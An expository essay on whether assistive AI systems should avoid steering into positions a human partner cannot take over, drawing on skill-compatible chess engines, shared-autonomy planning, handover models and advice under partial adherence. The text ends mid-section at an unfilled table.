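# Whether an AI system should avoid positions its human partner cannot handle

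## Handovers, and positions a partner cannot handle

An assistive AI system often does part of a task and leaves the rest to a person. A car steers itself along a motorway until it meets roadworks, then signals the driver to take the wheel. A coding agent writes two thirds of a program and stops because its budget has run out. The person has to continue from wherever the system stopped, and some of those points are far easier for the system to handle than for the person. Engineering, ethics and law all bear on whether a system that can predict this should avoid such points, and how much it should give up to do so.

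Suppose that a strong chess engine and a weak club player share the white pieces, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them plays it, with no consultation. The engine sacrifices a rook, which wins only if White follows up with a quiet king move that hardly any human would look for. White wins if the engine keeps getting the move, but if the club player gets the next one, White is probably just a rook down. A duller move would have kept a smaller advantage that the club player could have held.

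Commentators call such choices "engine moves". Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran matches under these coin-toss rules with a program in place of the club player. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), they warn that engine moves "may strand a weaker agent" where a good next action exists but the agent cannot find it. They call a strong system skill-compatible if a weaker partner can follow up its actions well.

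Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University and a co-author of the chess study, discussed this problem in a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *AI's Models of the World, and Ours*. According to ICML's abstract, a mismatch between a system's model of the world and our own can produce measurable situations in which the system has inadvertently "set us up to fail". Kleinberg's examples were a chess engine with a weaker partner and a route-finding model that runs into an unexpected detour. The engine's makers trained it to win when it plays every move itself, and by that standard it makes no mistake. But once the engine also has a usable prediction of its partner's next move, it is harder to say that it sets the partner up to fail inadvertently.

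### The terms

A *handover* here is the moment when control of a shared task passes from the AI system to the human partner. It may be planned, requested by the system or the person, or forced by a failed sensor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a "handoff" in aviation moves control or surveillance of an aircraft from one control centre to another, and in medicine moves responsibilities from one doctor to another. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), the handoff goes the opposite way, from a person to a machine, which then acts without review.

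The *partner* is the person who works with the system and may have to continue the task. A *position* is the state of the task, including the time and information available to whoever acts next. A chessboard with ten minutes left on the clock is therefore a different position from the same board with ten seconds left.

Each position has two values. Its *continuation value* is the expected result if the AI system keeps control. Its *takeover value* is the expected result if the partner takes over and acts as this partner would. If a task can only succeed or fail, both values are probabilities of success. After the rook sacrifice, the continuation value might be 0.95 and the takeover value 0.20, even though the club player could legally play the same winning move as the engine.

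To estimate a takeover value in advance, a system needs a *partner model*: a predictor of what the partner will do in a given position, mistakes included. If m(a | s) is the probability that the partner takes action a in position s, and s′ is the position that follows, the takeover value is an average weighted by those probabilities:

T(s) = Σₐ m(a | s) · T(s′)

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, where the result is known. Using a maximum instead of the average in the same formula would give the best result the partner could achieve, which is often much higher.

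*Steering away* means choosing earlier actions to avoid positions with a low takeover value, even if doing so gives up some continuation value.

Control engineers have a close counterpart to the two values. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) give every state of a machine one value under human control and another under autonomous control. They compare the difference with the cost of switching to determine when control should pass. Their values are expected future costs, so lower is better. They also let control pass back later, so their value for human control is not quite a takeover value. They study when to switch from a given state, whereas steering away concerns the earlier choice of which state to be in when a switch may come.

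When the partner is an AI model, an experimenter can measure the takeover value by rewinding the task. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let a capable model work through computing tasks, replayed its recorded actions to restore the workspace at a chosen point, and had a weaker, cheaper model finish from there. One task was to fit peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. When the weaker model took over at the 30% point, it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system and failed. The capable model succeeded from the same point. With only one run of each, this suggests that the position had a good continuation value but a bad takeover value. An experimenter cannot rewind a person, because someone who has done the task once no longer comes to it fresh, so a system with a human partner has to rely on its partner model.

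### What makes a position one the partner cannot handle

A partner cannot handle a position if the position's continuation value is acceptable but its takeover value is not. The acceptable level depends on the stakes. A 0.85 chance of success may be enough for finishing a spreadsheet, but it is not enough for landing an aircraft.

A partner may be able to handle a position that is difficult. A crosswind landing is hard for a competent pilot, who may be slightly less likely than the autopilot to do it well, but the pilot can handle it if the chance of doing it well is still acceptable.

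Positions that are lost whoever acts also fall outside the definition. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) calls a state a "dead end" if the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help, and a "live state" otherwise. A Mars rover that has drained its battery and cannot recharge it is at a dead end. A system has reason to avoid dead ends whether or not it has a partner, because they ruin its own prospects too. A position that only the partner cannot handle is easier to miss, because it looks fine by the system's own evaluation. It can even be a live state in Zilberstein's sense, because some human could still reach the goal, though perhaps not this partner.

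The takeover value can also exceed the continuation value. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes a data-analysis task that an agent called Manus had failed because it could not find the right files. Once a human worker had collected them from the directory, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the human worker alone. While the agent was stuck, its continuation value was close to nothing and the takeover value was high, so it should have handed over.

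The closest published concept to the definition is "handoff robustness". In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) count a strong model's solution as intelligible to a weaker model if the solution still succeeds when parts of it are randomly handed off to the weaker model. Their example is the proof that the first n natural numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A model that knows a lot of mathematics might begin by defining a generating function, which is correct but would leave many human collaborators unable to continue. Far more people could continue a proof by induction, which begins by checking the case n = 1.

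Handoff robustness describes a whole solution under random interruptions, whereas a takeover value describes a single position, so a good average can hide a few terrible positions. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics and then made it alternate reasoning steps with its own earlier, weaker version. With four attempts at each problem, it kept 94.3% of its solo score, while a model that had trained alongside the weaker version kept 99.8%. The first model's loss of less than 6% suggests that the weaker version could continue from most of the steps it inherited. But the test was lenient, because the two models started as identical copies and the stronger one got control back a step later, in time to repair some of the damage, which is help that a driver taking over from a self-driving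 car may not get.

### Why the same position can be safe for one partner and not for another

Designers cannot draw up a fixed list of positions to avoid, because the takeover value depends on the partner's style as well as skill. In the chess experiments, engines adapted to one weak partner lost when teamed with another of about the same strength but a very different style.

The timing of a handover matters too. Zilberstein cites driving research in which drivers who did not scan across a curve about five to eight seconds before approaching it failed to slow down enough. The same driver on the same road is in quite a different position if the car hands over three seconds before a bend rather than fifteen.

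What the partner knows can matter as much. Li and colleagues had the capable model Kimi K3 hand over to the much smaller Qwen 3.8 30% of the way through long software-engineering tasks. The smaller model finished 69.9% of the tasks when it received the full history of the work directly, and 56.6% when it received the same history as a log file to consult as needed. It inherited identical files in both cases, so the 13-point gap came from the form of the briefing. When the handover came 75% of the way through, the smaller model finished 76.1% of the tasks with either form.

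A fuller briefing did not always give better results, however. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the log file did slightly better at the 30% point (56.6% against 54.9%). Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly because that model does not expose its full reasoning, so the history contains less information.

The same concern arises for human drivers. The FIA, the international motoring federation, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a vehicle's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate the system safely.

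### A choice between two routes

Suppose that a system can finish a task by route A or by route B. Route A succeeds with probability 0.98 if the system continues and 0.40 if the partner takes over. Route B succeeds with probability 0.93 if the system continues and 0.85 if the partner takes over. Let p be the probability of a handover along the way, and suppose for the moment that it is the same on both routes. The overall chances of success are then:

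Route A: 0.98(1 − p) + 0.40p = 0.98 − 0.58p

Route B: 0.93(1 − p) + 0.85p = 0.93 − 0.08p

The two are equal when 0.05 = 0.50p, or p = 0.10. Route A is better below that value, and route B is better above it.

| Handover probability | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.968 | 0.928 | A, by 4 points |
| 0.10 | 0.922 | 0.922 | Equal |
| 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.890 | B, by 20 points |

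If a system's makers evaluate it only on tasks it finishes alone, they are in effect assuming p = 0, and the system will take route A every time. The break-even point is low because route A is better by only 5 points if the system continues, while route B is better by 45 points if the partner takes over. Dividing 0.05 by the sum of 0.05 and 0.45 gives a break-even point of 0.10. The same calculation works for any pair of routes where one is better if the system continues and the other is better if the partner takes over.

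The answer can change a lot with the inputs. If a good briefing raised the partner's chance on route A from 0.40 to 0.70, the break-even point would rise to 0.25, and the system could take the faster or cleverer route much more often. The probability of a handover may also differ between the routes. If route A led to a handover one time in twenty and route B half the time, A would succeed with probability 0.951 and B with 0.890, because B's being easier for the partner would not make up for the more frequent handovers.

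The figure of 0.40 should represent the partner's chance of success under the conditions in which handovers occur. Many handovers happen when a sensor has failed or the system is in a situation it cannot handle, so a partner model fitted to calm conditions would set the figure too high.

### The detour

Kleinberg's navigation example comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained neural networks to predict each next turn. One network learned only from shortest routes. Between pairs of places it had not seen before, 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

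Then, with a fixed probability at each turn, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it carry on from there. They made sure a valid route to the destination always remained. The figures below give the share of rides that stayed on real streets and reached the destination, for the network trained on shortest routes and for one trained on random walks through the city.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
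|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks. Training rides on shortest routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two rides in three should have had none. Most of the rides that did have a detour seem to have failed.

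The comparison between the two networks is confounded, because the random-walk network was much larger and had trained on about thirty times as many rides. But size alone does not explain the difference, since a third network, as large as the random-walk one and trained on slightly perturbed shortest routes, fell to 0.03 at a 10% detour rate.

In this experiment, the same network chose the route and failed after the interruption, so the result is analogous to a bad handover but not an example of one. Preparing only for an undisturbed run is a risk in both cases. The positions after a detour were still recoverable, and a system with a correct map would have got through every time.

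Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to an incoherent internal map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the inside of the random-walk network and found a faithful map. On long and unlikely routes, the network's internal signal for its own location weakens, other locations interfere, and it makes turns that are legal somewhere else. When they strengthened the correct signal or suppressed the interference, performance largely recovered. Their explanation concerns the sturdier of the two networks in the table, but the distinction between having a bad map and losing one's place on a good one is useful for human partners too. They may know a task thoroughly and still fail after a handover because they do not know its current state. A briefing might help such a partner more than an easier route.

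### What else a system can do

Steering away from a position the partner cannot handle is one option, but another often sacrifices less. The simplest alternative is to warn the partner that a handover may be coming. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposed a car that simulates its own plans some way ahead, so that it can alert the driver before it reaches, say, a construction zone. The paper described the design and a simulator study to test it, but gave no results. A warning helps only if the partner can act on it. The club player, told that the next move is critical, may think for ten minutes and still not find it.

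A system can also brief the partner on what it has done, what it was about to do and what is still unresolved. Wiehr and colleagues wanted the car to explain why the driver has to take over as well as when. A forced handover may leave no time for a briefing.

Handing over earlier, while the position is still easy, avoids some of that pressure. A driver who takes the wheel a kilometre before the roadworks has that distance to get used to the traffic. But the weaker party then does more of the work, including some that the system would have done better.

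The opposite choice is to keep control until the hard part is over. In the Raman task, the capable model went on to work out and check the coordinate conversion, and the weaker model that took over at 45% passed. Li and colleagues found that successful takeovers tended to come once a working draft existed, tests had given some feedback, and only narrow repairs or checks remained. Recognising that moment can be difficult. When they instructed the capable models to hand over as soon as they saw these signs, Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did in six, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all of them. The researchers eventually trained a separate detector to decide when to hand over.

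Finally, a system can stop safely and wait. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain irregularities, and engineers on Earth then work out a new plan. Zilberstein reserves the word "strong" for systems that plan with a model of human actions and always maintain a safe state. A realistic model of human actions would include delay and error. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, sets out formal requirements to guarantee that whoever is in control, machine or human, can always act competently.

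Regulators have taken up part of this idea for cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says that a system which relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, called a "Mitigated Risk Condition".

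Stopping works when waiting does little harm, as when a car waits on the hard shoulder for its driver. But a chess clock keeps running, and an aircraft on final approach has to land or go around. In tasks like those, a system that has already reached a position its partner cannot handle may have no safe way to wait, and its chance to avoid the position came several moves earlier.

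## How a system can plan around its partner's mistakes

To avoid a bad position several moves ahead, a system has to account for its partner's likely mistakes when choosing what to do now. Hamade and colleagues built three chess engines that do this in different ways and tested each against an engine that does not account for its partner.

### Leela, Maia and two kinds of team chess

Leela, the engine that ignores its partner, is an open-source program based on the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates a board and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations then selects one. At the settings in this study, Leela has an Elo rating of about 3050, well above human level.

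The weak player is Maia, a program trained on tens of millions of games between people of a given skill level. It predicts the move a person at that level would make and plays it, without searching ahead. Most of the experiments used the weakest version, Maia 1100, which imitates players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess. Those players are better than roughly a fifth of the players there.

The tag-team game uses the coin-toss rules from the first section, with one strong and one weak player on each side. In the other game, "hand and brain", teammates share every move. The strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks objectively worse moves because they suit a weaker hand. Hamade and colleagues compare tag-team chess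 to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over control at any moment. They compare hand and brain to software that filters a list of stocks from which a person makes the final pick.

### Three designs

The *tree-search agent* adds a search to Maia. Maia's predictions guide the search, so it explores continuations that weak players tend to play. This design does not need a superhuman engine.

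The *look-ahead agent* calculates the chance of winning over the next two moves, one by the opponents and one by its own team. Two coin tosses decide who plays them, so there are four equally likely cases. If 1 stands for a strong player and 0 for a weak one, the case 10 means that the opponents' strong player replies and the agent's own weak partner moves after that. The agent chooses the move m with the highest average:

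m* = argmaxₘ ¼ [w(m, 00) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 11)]

Here w(m, s) is the probability of winning after m and the next two moves. To calculate it, the agent needs a model of each of the other three players and a strong engine to evaluate the resulting position.

The rook sacrifice from the first section is worth 0.95 if the engine gets the next turn and 0.20 if the club player does. If the opponents' reply makes no difference, the sacrifice averages 0.575. A duller move worth 0.80 with the engine and 0.70 with the club player averages 0.75, so the look-ahead agent plays it. In hand and brain, the agent averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece and names the type with the best average.

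The *retrained agent* starts as a copy of Leela. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia, then trained the copy further on these games so that its evaluation of a board accounts for Maia playing some of the moves. Unlike the look-ahead agent, it does not have to call several other engines before each move.

### The results

The study measures success by win-share, the percentage of games won, with a draw counted as half a win. Two equal teams would each score 50. In the team games, each agent played with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and another Maia 1100.

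| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-search agent | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Retrained agent | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three agents lose heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, yet their teams beat Leela's team in both games. Greater strength cannot explain these wins. Similarity to the weak partner is not enough to explain them either, because Maia did badly in the strong role.

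A variant of the retrained agent shows the trade-off within a single design. Hamade and colleagues trained it only on Leela's moves from the mixed games, leaving out Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, far more than the standard version, but its tag-team score fell to 52%.

The researchers also used Leela to estimate how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the look-ahead agent's tag-team games, the agent lost 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16. The agent's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while the opposing Maia lost 4.21. The agent therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than the opposing Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than the identical Maia on the other team.

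With all three agents, the gap between the two Maias was widest when the team to move was close to winning. A weak player can do much more damage in a winning position than in one that is already lost. Considering who moves next therefore matters most in the positions that a strong engine rates highest.

### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

A gap between the two Maias can open because the agent's partner gets easier positions or because the opposing Maia gets harder ones. Only the first cause applies in a car or a hospital, where there is usually no weak opponent to exploit.

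Hamade and colleagues tried to separate tricking from helping. They define tricking as making the opposing Maia lose more on its next move, and helping as making the agent's own Maia lose less on the team's next turn. Because the two teams faced different boards, the researchers compared each Maia's performance after a strong player's move with its performance after a weak player's move. The figures below are in percentage points of winning chance, with Leela's effect in the same games in brackets.

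| Agent | Tricking | Helping, if the opposing Leela moves in between | Helping, if the opposing Maia moves in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-search | 0.54 (−0.03) | 0.46 (0.15) | 0.36 (0.26) |
| Look-ahead | 1.38 (−0.27) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Retrained | 0.25 (−0.01) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.21 (0.34) |

All three agents trick the opposing Maia. The look-ahead agent also helps its partner a great deal, but the retrained agent does not help measurably more than Leela does. This makes the study harder to apply, because Hamade and colleagues regard retraining as the most practical of the three methods.

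The look-ahead agent also has two reduced versions. One looks only at the opponents' next move, so it can trick them but cannot help its partner. It scored 62.5% in tag-team chess. The other assumes that the opposing Leela will always make the reply, so it has no reason to set traps and can only set up positions that suit its partner. It scored 57.0%. The full agent's 66.5% therefore overstates what an engine gains by helping its partner. The 57.0% is the better guide to a handover with no opponent, and it is still a clear win over Leela's team.

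In hand and brain, the evidence that the system helps its partner is weaker. The tree-search agent scored best, yet its hand played moves about 0.2 points worse than Maia would have chosen without guidance. Its advantage came from the opponents' mistakes. When it made its hand switch to a different piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. Only the look-ahead agent improved its own hand's moves, by about 0.3 points.

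Some effects took longer to appear. The researchers looked at moves by the two Maias when no strong player had made either of the previous two moves. The tree-search agent's Maia still lost 0.56 points less than its counterpart, and the retrained agent's lost 0.37 less. This advantage disappeared for the look-ahead agent's Maia, as one might expect, since that agent plans only two moves ahead.

A second analysis, which swapped the boards, supports the same conclusion. Maia lost 4.50 points after Leela's moves on boards from the tree-search team's games, and 3.89 after the tree-search agent's moves on boards from the Leela team's games. The kind of position mattered more than who had just moved. This is the closest the study comes to showing that an agent steered the game by choosing early which positions to reach, but it can't show whether the tree-search agent was making the game easier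 for its partner or harder for its opponent.

### When the partner model is wrong

In the main experiments, the agents planned with the same Maia that then played beside them, so their model of the partner was perfect. No system will have a perfect model of a human partner, so Hamade and colleagues also tested what happens when the model and the partner differ.

One experiment used versions of Maia adjusted to imitate particular people. For two players rated 1650 and 1950, a look-ahead agent that planned with that player's model scored 68% and 66.5%, respectively. When it planned with the generic Maia 1900 instead, it scored 57% and 53%.

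The researchers then took models of 23 other players, rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave the look-ahead agent the generic Maia closest in rating to each. The agent's median score was 53.3%. It won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23, and the results for the other five were inconclusive after 3,000 games each. A model of the average player at a similar rating therefore helps, but most of the benefit seems to depend on modeling the individual player.

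Overestimating skill did less harm than underestimating it. Agents built for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team, if sometimes narrowly, when they played with Maia 1100. Agents built for Maia 1100 often lost when they played with Maia 1900. The tree-search agent scored 41.5% in tag-team chess, and the retrained agent scored 37.5% in hand and brain. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for the weaker player take more risks to set traps, which backfire when the stronger opponent does not fall for them. If so, the difference comes more from tricking opponents than from helping partners, and it would be rash to conclude that a driving system should overestimate its driver.

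The agents did worst when their partner's mistakes differed from the ones they had planned for. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as strong as Maia 1100, though its mistakes were very different. With this partner, the look-ahead and retrained agents that had been successful with Maia each scored 44%. A team that simply used Leela would have scored 50% against an identical team, so planning around the wrong mistakes was worse than ignoring the partner. A look-ahead agent with a model of the weakened Stockfish scored 55%, so the method itself still worked.

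### Tests with people

All these weak partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues name experiments with human players as the natural next step. Models of human play have improved since. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate versions of Maia with one model that covers all skill levels. When people who challenged a bot on Lichess were randomly given the old or the new model, they asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time with the old one and 41.2% with the new one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model trained to predict people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. In games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie matched their level to within 49 Elo points on average. Both models played against people, so the tests do not show how useful either would be to a partner planning around a person's mistakes.

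One later experiment did put people and a chess program on the same side. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 members of a chess club play hand and brain with Maia, set to a rating of 1500. On every turn the person chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Their opponent was a bot with a rating close to their own.

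The pairs won 13 games, lost four and drew four. This record is weak evidence of how good a partner Maia is, because the players' chess ratings ranged from 400 to 2200 and nobody played with a different engine for comparison. On average, the players scored trust at only 3 out of 6 and team cohesion at only 2.4.

Moves made just after a player switched roles had an expected loss about 29% higher than moves on other turns, as measured by Stockfish. Players may have switched when they were already in difficulty, although the positions before the choice did not differ on a measure of how critical they were. If switching roles itself causes some of the loss, a partner model based only on whole games a person played alone will overestimate how well that person plays the first move after a handover.

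In the interviews, some players described reasoning like the look-ahead agent's. One chose to be the brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another called this kind of reasoning "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also working out what the AI might do with it. That player gave it up when time ran short.

Maia was not built to be skill-compatible, so this work does not test whether the gains in the 2024 chess study carry over to people. There is also little other research to draw on. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classifies 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and lists human–AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

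### Planning for who will be in control

Robotics researchers encountered a similar problem in practical work. They often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty. A planning algorithm then computes the best action in every state. A machine that shares control with a person needs more than one set of probabilities, because the state that comes next may depend on which of them is acting.

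*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses two sets of probabilities, one for the machine and one for the human operator. In its example, a robot arm puts objects into a box. On its own, the robot succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones, while an operator controlling it remotely succeeds with 95% and 75%. With one attempt at an object of each size, the robot alone would succeed with both 42.5% of the time, and the operator 71.25%. If the operator takes over only for the large object, the figure is 63.75%, which is most of the improvement for half of the operator's work.

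Fu and Topcu also model the operator's attention. The operator can take over only when attentive, and staying attentive takes effort, so the planner looks for plans whose chance of success cannot be raised without demanding more effort from the operator.

Wray and colleagues make the current controller part of the state itself and allow for the possibility that a handover fails. If c is the current controller, ĉ the one who is supposed to take over and c′ the one who ends up in control, the probability of the next state and controller is

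T_c(s, a, s′) · ρ(c′ | s, c, ĉ)

T_c describes what happens to the task while c is acting, and ρ is the chance that control ends up with c′. In the driving example, the car can drive itself only on some roads. Before it reaches a road where it cannot, it sends the driver increasingly insistent messages, and it pulls over if the driver does not respond.

A planner that accounts for failed handovers will sometimes avoid roads that require one. Suppose a shortcut would save ten minutes, but the car cannot drive it and must hand over to the driver, and a failed handover would mean an hour by the roadside. On average, the shortcut saves time only if fewer than one handover in six fails. If the driver were distracted enough to fail more often than that, the planner would choose the longer road from the start.

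But this model treats the human as able to drive on every road, so the difficulty ends once the driver has the wheel. Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, object that such models otherwise assume perfect drivers. That assumption removes most of the problem, because if the partner never makes a mistake, a takeover has a low value only when the handover might fail.

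One model gives the operator a hidden condition, such as tiredness, that changes over time. In one test, a drone must take a good photograph at each of four places. A human operator succeeds on 90% of attempts when alert and 30% when tired, while the autopilot succeeds on 60%. The system cannot observe tiredness directly, so it infers it from the photographs.

Say the system puts the chance that the operator is alert at 80%. The operator's chance of a good photograph is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, better than the autopilot's. If the next photograph is bad, the probability that the operator was alert drops to

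(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

After one failure, the operator's chance of success is about 0.52, so the autopilot should take the next picture instead of the operator. The takeover value of a position can therefore fall during a shift even if the task stays the same.

In simulations, this method used less petrol than planners that assumed tiredness began at a fixed time or ignored the evidence from the photographs, but only by a few per cent at most. The operators were also simulated, and the planner was given their true success rates when alert and when tired. It could choose only who should act next. A natural next step would be to use the same estimate to choose the route, since a planner that predicts the operator will be tired later can avoid work that only an alert operator could do.

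Other researchers have developed parts of this approach. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) designed systems that learn from experience how much they can do alone, taking into account the burden of human assistance. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, consider several robots that share one fallible operator. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, add a step between choosing an action and carrying it out, in which a person may accept or reject the machine's proposal. The outcome can depend on how attentive the person is, because an inattentive person may not heed a suggestion.

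### Advice that a person may not follow

When a system only gives advice, every action is the person's, and the question is how often the person will do as the system recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, call this the adherence level, θ. They assume that people who do not follow the advice fall back on what they did before the system existed:

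π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

π_alg is the recommended way of acting, π_base is the person's usual practice and π_eff is the mixture that results. Tag-team chess has the same structure with θ at one half, except that a coin takes the place of the person's decision. Since there is no opponent here, any gain from adjusting the advice must come from allowing for what the person will do.

Their main example has five states, and they suggest a medical reading of it. A doctor's usual treatment leads to a good lasting result. A new treatment gives a small extra benefit and, if the doctor follows it up correctly, leads to the same result. But the doctor is not used to the new treatment and, out of habit, would follow it up wrongly, which leads to a bad lasting result. So the state after the new treatment has a high continuation value and a low takeover value. If each period counts half as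 much as the one before, the expected return from recommending the new treatment and its correct follow-up is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

| Adherence to the advice | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0% (usual practice) | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 95% | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.550 |

The advice is the best possible for a doctor who always follows it, but one who follows it only 90% of the time would do better without it, because it is dangerous to follow the first recommendation and not the second. If the doctor follows the advice less than 95% of the time, the system should recommend the usual treatment.

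Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large. The proof gives the future more and more weight, until the lasting harm of the wrong follow-up far exceeds the small benefit of the new treatment. This is a worst case, and in many tasks the loss will be modest or zero. Their remedy, which is more generally useful, is to compute the best advice for a given θ with a standard planning algorithm. That advice can never do worse than current practice, because the system can always recommend current practice. The guarantee requires the system to have accurate information about θ and the person's habits, and the weakened Stockfish showed what can happen when such information is wrong.

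The same advice is also optimal if people depart from it at the worst possible moments, as long as they follow it at least a fraction θ of the time. A designer can therefore find the best advice without knowing why people ignore the system.

People often ignore such systems. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in which merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.8%. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2022), who studied workers packing orders in Alibaba's warehouses. When the recommendation system changed its suggested box sizes for orders where it predicted workers would overrule it, workers departed from the suggestions 19.3% less and packing time fell by 4.5%. The adjustment was simple, but it was tested with real people doing real work.

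People are sometimes right to depart from advice. Some of Alibaba's workers fitted orders into smaller boxes than the system recommended, because it did not account for goods that could be folded or squeezed. If the doctor's habitual follow-up in the five-state example led to an especially good result instead of a bad one, following the advice half the time would return 0.775, more than either the doctor or the algorithm alone. A partner model has to include what the person does better than the system, or the system will avoid positions where a handover would have helped.

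### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, apply a similar idea to single decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. They compare an AI system to a doubles partner in tennis, where the best-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best choice. In their model, a person sees the system's recommendation and its level of confidence, then either accepts it or solves the problem without it. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β and solving the problem costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a, it pays to accept the recommendation when the system's confidence is at least

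c = a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the confidence threshold is 0.75. Below this threshold, the person ignores the system's recommendation, so its accuracy doesn't affect the team. It can therefore be worth making the system less accurate on uncertain cases if that makes it more often correct and confident on the others.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility instead of their own accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while the team's expected utility rose from 0.524 to just over 0.6. Across six datasets and two types of model, expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons.

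However, expected utility rises when a classifier becomes more confident in correct answers, even if the decision stays the same. When the researchers scored only the decisions the team would have made, the result was worse in nine of the twelve comparisons. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found classifiers that improved these decisions in four cases out of six, but the training method did not reliably find them. The model also assumed hypothetical people who were equally accurate on every case and perfectly rational about when to accept a recommendation.

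On a set of credit-risk data, a simple classifier trained to maximize the team's expected utility was always uncertain, so it left every decision to the person. The team's expected utility was therefore 0.5, the same as for the person alone. With the most accurate classifier, which was right 73% of the time, it was 0.487.

Later work has extended the idea from single recommendations to longer tasks, as with the chess agents and the language models that learn by alternating steps with a weaker model. Results with people have been mixed. Nargund and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human–AI teams often did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn against confusing two kinds of success, since a person may play better chess with an engine's help while the pair remains weaker than the engine alone.

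## When a partner's failure counts as foreseen

Whether a partner's failure counts as foreseen depends on how high a probability the partner model assigned to it and what evidence supported that probability. The model assigns some probability of failure to almost every position, so if any nonzero probability were enough, the system would count as having foreseen almost every mistake its partner made.

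Suppose a car hands control to its driver shortly before a bend, and the driver takes the bend too fast and leaves the road. Four different states of knowledge could have preceded this crash.

| State of knowledge before the crash | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|
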